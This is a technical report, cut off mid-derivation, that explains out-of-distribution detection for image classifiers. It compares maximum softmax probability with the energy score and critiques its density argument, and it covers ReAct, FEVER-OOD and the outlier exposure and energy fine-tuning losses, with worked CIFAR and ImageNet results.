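# Energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, and learning detectors from unlabelled wild data with WOODS and SAL

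## What an out-of-distribution detector has to do and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain. The usual setting is image classification, where a network trained to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes later receives pictures of other things. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but by default it labels it as a dish. The same mistake is much more serious in a self-driving car, where the survey recommends that the system issue a warning and hand control to the driver.

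Many detectors reduce the network's output for each input to a single score and reject the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed one such score, the energy score. Two later methods, WOODS (2022) and SAL (2024), train a detector on the unlabelled inputs that a system receives in deployment.

### Logits, softmax and the missing answer

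A classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each of its K classes. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(y) = e^(f_y) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)), where f_y is the logit of class y.

A network with three classes (cat, dog, truck) might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the network predicts "cat".

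The K probabilities add up to one for any picture, and the network returns the class with the largest probability, so it cannot return "none of these". Given a bicycle, it will return cat, dog or truck. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption.

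The exponential also makes the prediction look more certain than the logits do. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 7 increases the probability of "cat" from 0.936 to 0.997.

### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution of the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. This doesn't specify how different the other distribution has to be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second release of a public benchmark. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region of the space of inputs and labels holds more than that share while the ID distribution puts practically no probability there. Their example is a picture of a car, which is OOD for a data set of animals.

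For most purposes, it is more useful to distinguish shifts by what changes. Semantic shift introduces new classes, while covariate shift changes how images of the existing classes look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. Its examples are a vision system that is shown a bicycle for the first time (semantic) and one that has to work at night (covariate). An input can also differ on both axes. For example, a photograph of a house number does so for an animal classifier.

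In this report, "OOD" nearly always means "belongs to none of the trained classes". Yang and colleagues focus OOD detection on new classes because a classifier cannot label them correctly. They leave covariate shift, where known classes look different, mostly to research on generalisation, which aims to keep the classifier accurate despite the change. Zhang and colleagues agree, since a blurry dog is still a dog. But when they counted corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes as ID, most detectors became much worse at picking out the new classes, presumably because they respond to an unfamiliar look as well as to unfamiliar content. Whether that is a fault depends on the application, since an operator whose classifier loses accuracy after dark may well want the detector to flag night-time images.

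Researchers also grade OOD data by their distance from the ID data. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first release, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. For a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, small photographs of other objects are near, and handwritten digits are far. Some near-OOD classes are very close to ID classes. *OODformer* (2021) points to a standard pairing in which one data set has the class "truck" and the other has "pickup-truck". The distinction between near and far is less clear when the ID data have a thousand varied classes. For their largest benchmark, Zhang and colleagues stopped sorting OOD data by meaning and instead called data near if existing detectors performed poorly on them.

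### From a score to a detector, and how to grade it

A detector needs a score and a threshold. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts an input as ID when its score reaches the threshold and otherwise rejects it as OOD. With a higher threshold, the detector accepts fewer OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs.

Here are ten invented scores, five from ID inputs and five from OOD inputs, in descending order.

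| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. "Positive" means "accepted as ID", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. With only five ID inputs, no threshold accepts exactly 95% of them, so we use the highest threshold that accepts all five, which is 0.61. Two of the five OOD inputs score above it, at 0.95 and 0.72, so the FPR95 is 40%.

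AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The ID inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.94 and 0.88 score higher than four, and the one at 0.61 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

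FPR95 and AUROC can respond quite differently to the same change. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.61 to 0.75 cuts FPR95 from 40% to 20% but raises AUROC only from 84% to 88%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of the ID data, because they determine the threshold. Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are in deployment.

FPR@95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same class as positive. Liu and colleagues count ID as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores, that means catching all five OOD inputs, which requires rejecting everything up to 0.95. Three of the five ID inputs are then rejected too, so the rate is 60%, compared with 40% under the other convention.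 AUROC is 84% under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

### The image sets

Papers on out-of-distribution detection reuse a few public image datasets, and the ID data usually comes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) notes that no class appears in both datasets.

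The usual OOD datasets are SVHN (house numbers from street-view photographs), Textures (surfaces and patterns), Places365 (scenes of many kinds), LSUN (scenes of ten kinds) and iSUN (natural scenes, from an eye-tracking project). Liu and colleagues use two versions of LSUN, one with the images cropped to size and one with them shrunk.

These datasets are all far-OOD for a CIFAR classifier. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) puts LSUN and iSUN in that group with the others, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still classes SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD. A good average over these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a detector can tell pickup trucks from trucks.

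Some of the sets also have defects. The shrunken LSUN pictures contain visible resizing artefacts, which a detector can use to recognise them without learning anything about their content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) reports results on both that version and a more carefully downscaled one, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the shrunken version from their benchmark. They also removed 1,305 Places365 pictures whose content overlapped with the ID classes, where a detector that correctly accepted the picture would have been marked wrong.

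### The 2016 baseline and why it fails

The most obvious score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability of the predicted class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treated low values as a sign of an error or an OOD input. MSP needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that MSP was a poor measure of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits, fed random noise, gave its predicted class a probability of 91% on average. MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. With photographs of scenes as OOD data, AUROC was 95% when the ID data was CIFAR-10 and 91% when it was CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for others to improve on.

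FPR95 gives a bleaker picture. Liu and colleagues measured MSP on a WideResNet, a common type of image network, and got these results:

| OOD set | FPR95, CIFAR-10 as ID (%) | FPR95, CIFAR-100 as ID (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 83.29 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 84.59 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 82.84 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 66.54 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 52.15 | 82.42 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 82.80 |
| Average | 51.04 | 80.41 |

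Although the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 in the same experiment was 90.90%, the detector accepted half of the OOD images as in-distribution. For CIFAR-100, it accepted four out of five. Near-OOD data is not always harder for MSP to detect than far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues found that it was harder on CIFAR-10 (AUROC of 88.03% near, 90.73% far) but easier on CIFAR-100 (80.27% near, 77.76% far).

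Part of the explanation is that networks can be almost certain about inputs far from anything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ReLU network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
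2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one of them and stays there.
3. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, one logit pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax turns a lead without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

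The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values here lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested the effect by scaling up noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

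Ordinary pictures show a milder version of the same thing. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 80% on SVHN and 74% on LSUN classrooms. Its FPR95 on SVHN was 78%, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 48% with the same ID data, OOD data and score. The two groups trained different networks, so an MSP figure depends on the particular classifier at least as much as on MSP.

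Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that operate on the classifier's output cannot identify the inputs in their theorem, and that rescaling the softmax does not help. But their proof concerns probabilities, and does not by itself settle whether a score computed directly from the logits would also fail.

A more basic objection to MSP would hold even for a network with sensible confidence. An ID picture that could equally be a cat or a dog rightly gets an MSP of about 0.5, even though it is not unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores based on uncertainty conflate being unsure between known classes with being OOD. They argue that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. I think they are right about MSP, because it measures doubt between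 the known classes, and a new kind of input need not cause such doubt.

MSP also discards information because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of −6, −9 and −10, although the second set contains far less support for every class. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture gets an MSP of 1.0 and an SVHN house number gets 0.99. The two images' logits differ much more than these probabilities do, and the energy score uses the logits.

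## Scoring a trained classifier by energy

The energy score reduces a classifier's logits to one number without first turning them into probabilities. Anyone with access to a trained network's logits can compute it without retraining the network. The formula comes from energy-based models, which assign a number E(x, y), the energy, to each pair of input x and label y. A low energy means the input and label fit together well.

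### From softmax to energy

An energy-based model turns energies into label probabilities with a formula from statistical physics, the Gibbs distribution:

p(y | x) = e^(−E(x, y)) / (e^(−E(x, 1)) + … + e^(−E(x, K)))

Softmax is the same formula with the logit f_y(x) in place of −E(x, y), so Liu and colleagues define the energy of a label as its negative logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). Under this definition, any softmax classifier is already an energy-based model, without any change to its weights.

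A detector needs one score for the input as a whole, not one for each label. The denominator of softmax provides it, because it sums over all the labels. Minus the logarithm of that sum is the free energy of the input, and this is the energy score:

E(x) = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The picture with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck had a denominator of 58.3, so its energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. Energy is usually close to minus the largest logit, as it is here. The log of the denominator is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. That limit is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. When one logit is much larger than the others, the excess is almost zero.

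The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and keep the K logits, without applying softmax.
2. Compute the log of the sum of their exponentials (log-sum-exp). This is −E(x), the negative energy, and a higher value means a more familiar input.
3. Before deployment, do the same for a set of ID inputs that the network did not train on, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of them exceed.
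4. Accept a new input as ID if its negative energy is above the threshold. Otherwise reject it as OOD.

The third step uses held-out inputs because training tends to lower the energy of the training images. A threshold based on those images would probably reject too many new ID images.

The full formula also contains a temperature T, which divides every logit before the exponential and multiplies the result: E(x) = −T log(e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T)). Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and FPR95 got worse as T grew. This may be because, for very large T, the energy approaches a constant minus the average of the logits, so the largest logit counts no more than any other. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving T at 1, which also means the score has no parameter to tune. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent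 Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, applied the score to text and found that temperatures between 0.5 and 1 worked relatively well.

### What MSP discards

MSP divides the exponential of the largest logit, f_max, by the same sum that appears in the energy. Taking logarithms gives

log MSP = f_max + E(x)

For a familiar input, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms largely cancel. MSP keeps only the remainder. Here are two invented sets of logits in which the remainder is identical:

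| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 10 | −10.0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 5 | −5.0 |

The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from every logit. No threshold on MSP can separate the two inputs, but a threshold of 7 on the negative energy accepts the first and rejects the second.

In the real pair from Liu and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 picture and the SVHN house number have almost equal MSPs, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. From the identity above, their largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the largest logit accounts for nearly all of the difference in energy. A single chosen pair shows only that the two scores can disagree, not which one is right more often.

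### The results from 2020

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on the same trained networks. The table gives the energy score's FPR95 and its change from MSP in percentage points.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 as ID (%) | Change | CIFAR-100 as ID (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 52.79 | −6.49 | 79.41 | −3.88 |
| SVHN | 35.59 | −12.90 | 85.82 | +1.23 |
| Places365 | 40.14 | −19.34 | 80.56 | −2.28 |
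| LSUN, cropped | 8.26 | −22.54 | 35.32 | −31.22 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 27.58 | −24.57 | 79.47 | −2.95 |
| iSUN | 33.68 | −22.35 | 81.04 | −1.76 |
| Average | 33.01 | −18.03 | 73.60 | −6.81 |

On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 falls from 51.04% to 33.01%, with an improvement on every OOD set. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 80.41% to 73.60%, but this average is misleading because three quarters of the gain comes from cropped LSUN. Over the other five sets, FPR95 falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, so the detector still accepts about four in five OOD images.

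On CIFAR-10, the improvement is smaller when measured by AUROC, which rises on average only from 90.90% to 91.88%. AUROC falls on two of the sets, from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN. FPR95 improves on both, so energy must do better than MSP at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and worse at some stricter thresholds. An operator willing to reject more ID images might therefore do better with MSP on inputs like these. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rises from 75.53% to 79.56%, and it improves on all six sets, including SVHN, where FPR95 got worse.

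With SVHN as the ID data, energy lowered average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83%. It also lowered FPR95 on other networks. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) measured both scores on a ResNet-18, a different type of image network. FPR95 fell from 56.71% to 35.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.72% to 71.93% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 66.95% to 58.41% with ResNet-50, a larger network.

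In their text experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether a detector could pick out requests to a dialogue system that fell outside 150 known intents. Replacing MSP with energy raised the share of unknown requests the detector caught from 41.40% to 68.10%. The F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, rose from 44.86% to 69.64%.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues also compared energy with two other post-hoc scores. ODIN computes MSP after raising the temperature and slightly altering the input, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far the network's internal features for an input lie from the nearest class average. On CIFAR-10, energy had the lowest average FPR95 of the three, with ODIN at 35.71% and Mahalanobis at 37.08%. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis had by far the lowest, at 54.04%. But it needs tuning and a separately trained classifier, and Sun and colleagues measured its FPR95 at 87.43%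 on ImageNet. The methods rank differently again in later benchmarks, discussed below.

### Whether energy tracks the density of the inputs

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for using energy. They describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", which would mean that low energy marks the inputs that the ID distribution produces often. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the steps. Suppose that the logits define a joint density over inputs and labels, p(x, y) = e^(f_y(x)) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Summing over the labels and taking logarithms gives

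−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by this density.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) is the density that the logits define, and ordinary training does not make it match the density of the data because it fits only the probability of each label given the input. Adding the same number c(x) to every logit, where c(x) can depend on the input, changes the energy from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). The predictions, probabilities and training loss stay the same because softmax cancels c(x).

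Since c(x) can be any function, it can produce any ranking of inputs by energy. Setting c(x) = E(x) gives every input an energy of zero, so the detector performs at chance. Setting c(x) = 2E(x) flips the sign of every energy and reverses the ranking. This would lower the CIFAR-10 detector's average AUROC from 91.88% to 8.12% without changing the classifier's predictions or confidence. A low training loss therefore does not by itself guarantee that energy tracks density.

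Sun and colleagues use a shift of this kind in their theoretical analysis. They add a positive constant to every weight in the network's last layer and point out that the output probabilities do not change. Each logit rises by that constant times the sum of the activations entering the layer. This sum differs between inputs, so the ranking of inputs by energy can change.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, construct a case in which the density is known. Each class is a bell curve (a Gaussian) of the same shape around its own centre, and all classes are equally common. If each class's logit is minus half the squared distance from the input to that class's centre, the logits give the correct class probabilities, and their energy equals minus the log density, up to a constant. Expanding the square produces a term that depends on the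 input but not on the class. Without this term, a single linear layer can compute the logits. The class probabilities stay the same, but the energy changes.

In one dimension, with centres at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the linear logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. The energies work out as follows:

| Input x | True density | Energy, squared-distance logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
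| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.20 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 (far from both) | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 32.0 | −18.0 |

With the linear logits, the point at 10 gets the lowest energy of the three, although the data practically never contain it.

Morteza and Li's remedy, called GEM, fits one Gaussian per class to the features in the network's last hidden layer and takes the log-sum-exp of the resulting squared-distance logits. On CIFAR-100 this cut FPR95 from 73.60% to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10 FPR95 rose from 33.01% to 37.21%, though AUROC improved from 91.88% to 93.23%. GEM matches the density only if the features are Gaussian, and its results are nearly the same as those of the older Mahalanobis score, despite its better theory.

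Even if the energy score matched density perfectly, it might not be enough for OOD detection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found densities from deep generative models unreliable for this task. Morteza and Li mention a well-known failure in which such models could not tell CIFAR-10 pictures from SVHN house numbers.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of ID data overall. For an image with the true label y, the training loss is −log p(y | x) = E(x, y) − E(x). A gradient step lowers the energy of the true label and raises the energies of the other labels. They conclude that E(x) falls overall because the true label usually dominates the sum inside it.

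This mostly holds for images the network already classifies correctly. If a small step could move the logits freely, it would raise the true logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lower each other logit in proportion to its own probability p_j. The energy then falls if p_y(1 − p_y) is larger than the sum of the squared p_j, which is always true when p_y is above one half. For a confident mistake, with 0.1 on the true label and 0.9 on a wrong one, the energy rises instead. The argument also covers only training images. An OOD image passes through the same weights, so its energy may fall too.

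The same calculation suggests why energy works fairly well in practice, even though adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The changes to the logits in a step add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The average logit therefore tends to stay near zero, and large shifts of all the logits together should be rare. A network trained this way would seldom produce both of the invented sets of logits above. Its energy mainly reflects how far the top logit is above the average logit, whereas MSP depends mostly on how far it is above the second-highest.

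The theorem of Hein and colleagues left open whether scores based on raw logits also fail on inputs that are scaled up without limit. As an input is scaled up, every logit eventually changes at a constant rate. If the logits average zero and do not all level off, at least one must keep growing. The energy then falls without limit and the detector accepts the input, so energy fails on the same kind of extreme input as MSP. The density argument does not justify using energy, so the case for it rests on measured detection results.

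### Blind spots in the last layer

The energy score can also miss inputs whose features are unusual but whose logits are not. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to the last layer of a typical classifier, which multiplies the features by a matrix of weights to produce K logits. If there are more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every logit unchanged. These changes form the null space of the matrix.

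For example, suppose a network has three features and two classes, with the cat logit equal to the first feature and the dog logit equal to the second. Images with features (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 40) have the same logits and therefore the same energy, even though their third features are very different. MSP, like any other score that uses only the logits, can't distinguish them either.

The null space of a real network can be large. The WideResNet in the FEVER-OOD experiments has 128 features, so with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 its null space has at least 118 dimensions. Some feature changes outside the null space also have almost no effect on the logits. If the dog logit were 0.01 times the second feature, moving that feature by 100 would change the logit by only 1. Leaving aside the null space, the smallest singular value of the weight matrix is the least change in the logits per unit of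 change in the features.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose remedies that require training:

- Null space reduction inserts an extra linear layer that compresses the features to a smaller number r before the last layer. With r equal to the number of classes, the last layer's null space normally disappears.
- The least singular value regulariser adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks.
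- The condition number regulariser penalises the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so that the logits respond more evenly to changes in different directions.

The extra compression layer is also linear and has its own null space, so any feature difference it removes still cannot reach the logits. If the compression helps, it is probably because the network learns to put more useful information into the remaining features.

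In the ICCV 2025 version, Isaac-Medina and colleagues added these remedies to VOS, FFS and Dream-OOD. All three train the network with synthetic outliers and then use its energy, so the results below don't show how the remedies would affect the plain post-hoc score. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, and the right-hand columns give the setting with the best average AUROC.

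| ID data and baseline | FPR95 before (%) | FPR95 after (%) | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 33.66 ± 2.21 | 28.22 ± 4.18 | 92.15 | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD | 50.96 ± 1.44 | 42.77 ± 2.10 | 88.06 | 89.98 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 39.33 ± 1.08 | 36.50 ± 1.67 | 91.84 | 92.74 |

The gains are averages from the best of several settings, and the best setting differs between datasets. On ImageNet-100, the singular value regulariser without compression raised FPR95 from 39.33% to about 65%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suspect that adding it to an already trained last layer disrupted the features. With the features compressed to 100 dimensions, the condition number regulariser prevented the CIFAR-100 models from converging.

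The results also give mixed support to the null-space explanation. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, completely removing the last layer's null space worked best. On CIFAR-10, doing so with VOS raised FPR95 above the baseline, to 37.61%, and lowered classification accuracy from 94.83% to 91.95%. The best CIFAR-10 setting kept 96 features, which leaves a null space of at least 86 dimensions. The algebra proves that blind spots exist, but not that many OOD images fall into them.

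In the conclusion of their conference paper, Isaac-Medina and colleagues claim a 10.13% reduction in false positives. This matches the fall from 39.98% to 35.93% on ImageNet-100 that they reported in the 2024 preprint, but the later five-run averages give a relative reduction of 7.2%.

Across runs of the unmodified VOS baseline, FPR95 on SVHN had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. A difference of a few points on one OOD set, measured on one trained network, may therefore be due to chance, including in the earlier results.

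### Reshaping activations before computing energy

Some post-hoc methods keep the energy formula but alter the activations that produce the logits. Sun and colleagues found that OOD images often produce unusually high activations in a few units of the last hidden layer, while the average activations for ID images are nearly constant across units. These high activations can raise the logits, which lowers the energy and makes an OOD image score more like an ID image.

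ReAct caps each activation at a fixed ceiling c and then computes the logits and the energy as usual. It sets c at the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data, which leaves most ID activations unchanged. The percentile was chosen using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ReAct cut the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. The effect was largest on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where FPR95 fell from 55.72% to 20.38%. On Textures it fell only from 53.72% to 47.30%. With CIFAR as the ID data, FPR95 fell less than with ImageNet, from 35.60% to 32.91% for CIFAR-10 and from 71.93% to 59.61% for CIFAR-100.

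ReAct gives up energy's freedom from tuning, and the choice of ceiling matters a good deal:

| Percentile for the ceiling | FPR95 (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 58.41 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 44.57 | 75.12 |
| 95th | 35.39 | 74.76 |
| 90th | 31.43 | 73.75 |
| 80th | 41.51 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 74.62 | 67.14 |

Capping activations anywhere from the 80th to the 99th percentile beats the plain energy score, but capping them at the 65th is much worse than not capping them. Capping also lowers classification accuracy, but the system can avoid this loss by using the capped activations for detection and the original ones to classify the inputs it accepts.

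Sun and colleagues trace the high activations partly to batch normalisation, which rescales each activation with a mean and variance from the training data. When they used statistics from a batch of OOD images instead, the activations looked normal and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%. This is not possible in deployment, where nobody knows in advance which inputs are OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had erratic activations on OOD images, so batch normalisation is not the whole explanation. ReAct reduced average FPR95 by about 15 points for one of these kinds and 24 for the other.

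For each input, ASH (activation shaping) sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero and keeps only the largest ones. Some versions then rescale the remaining activations or make them all equal before the network computes its logits.

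## Fine-tuning with a clean set of outliers

The energy score and its post-hoc variants use a network trained only on ID data. An operator who also has images known to be OOD can fine-tune the network to give ID and OOD inputs clearly different scores. Two training losses are common for this, one based on the softmax probabilities and the other on the energy.

### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed adding a second term to the ordinary classification loss. The first term still rewards the right label on ID images. The second rewards the network for giving every class the same probability on outliers:

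loss = average over ID images of −log p(y) + λ × average over outliers of H(x)

H(x) = −(log p(1) + … + log p(K)) / K

H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities. Its minimum is log K, reached when all K probabilities are equal. If the picture with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck were an outlier, H would be 2.40, compared with a minimum of 1.10. Training would lower the cat logit and raise the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images, and classification accuracy hardly changed.

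Since log p(k) equals the logit f_k plus the energy E(x), H can also be written as

H(x) = −E(x) − (average logit)

Lowering H raises the energy if the average logit stays the same. But adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing H, so OE determines an outlier's probabilities but not its energy. For example, three logits of 0 and three logits of 10 both give the minimum H of 1.10, although their energies are −1.1 and −11.1.

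After training, the standard OE detector scores inputs with MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues found that H itself worked slightly better on the same networks, raising average AUROC from 97.81% to 97.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.89% to 88.46% on CIFAR-100. By the identity above, H is close to the negative energy whenever the average logit is near zero.

### The energy fine-tuning loss

Liu and colleagues replaced the second term with a penalty on the energies themselves. It has two margins, m_in for ID images and m_out for outliers:

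penalty = average over ID images of (max(0, E(x) − m_in))² + average over outliers of (max(0, m_out − E(x)))²

Each half is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of its margin and grows with the square of the distance from the margin on the other. The penalty applies to ID images with energy above m_in and to outliers with energy below m_out. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times this penalty.

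The best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 for ID images and −5 for outliers. The CIFAR-10 picture and the SVHN house number from the earlier example, with the house number standing in for a training outlier, would start with these penalties:

| Picture | Energy | Margin | Distance from margin | Penalty | After the 0.1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | −11.19 | −23 | 11.81 | 139.5 | 13.9 |
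| SVHN (outlier) | −7.11 | −5 | 2.11 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The ID picture has the larger effect on training at first, because its largest logit has to rise from about 11 to about 23 to reach its margin. Much of the early training therefore strengthens the network's response to familiar images. The house-number image needs a much smaller change in the other direction.

Anyone implementing the method should use the margins in the paper's appendix, where m_in is −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and m_out is −5 for both. The main text says that Liu and colleagues chose m_in from −3, −5 and −7, and m_out from −15, −19, −23 and −27, but those two ranges must be the wrong way round. If m_in were −5 and m_out were −23, both pictures in the table would have a penalty of zero before any training, so the loss would have no effect on them. Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper on energy-based models also follows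 the appendix's order, with margins of −25 for ID images and −7 for outliers.

Liu and colleagues found that training was more stable with two separate margins than with a seemingly simpler single hinge on the difference between the two energies. With the single hinge, the difference settled down during training, but the energies themselves kept drifting.

Wu and colleagues prefer the difference between two energies because it cancels log Z, the constant that separates energy from minus the log density. Log Z changes as the weights change, so lowering the energy of ID images doesn't necessarily raise their density. Their version gave an average AUROC of 88.03% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.32% for the two hinges, and 96.30% compared with 96.22% on CIFAR-10. I don't find these results decisive, because the two versions also used different learning rates and loss weights, and both trained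 on distorted ID images instead of real outliers. A classifier's energy need not track the density of the data, so preserving the link between them is a weak reason to change the loss.

### What the two losses converge to

It helps to work out what each loss would produce with unlimited data and a network that can give any output for any input. Here, p_in(x) is how common an input x is in the ID data, and p_out(x) is how common it is in the outlier set.

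For energy fine-tuning, setting the derivative of the penalty to zero gives

E(x) = r × m_in + (1 − r) × m_out, where r = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

The classification loss doesn't interfere, because the network can reach this energy by shifting all its logits together, which leaves every class probability unchanged. Ordinary training doesn't determine this shift, but the two hinge terms do. The ideal energy then depends only on r, the probability that x came from the ID data in an even mix of the two sets.

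For OE, the ideal probability of each class is a weighted average of its true probability and 1/K. The detector's score becomes

MSP = s × (probability of the likeliest class) + (1 − s) / K, where s = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ × p_out(x))

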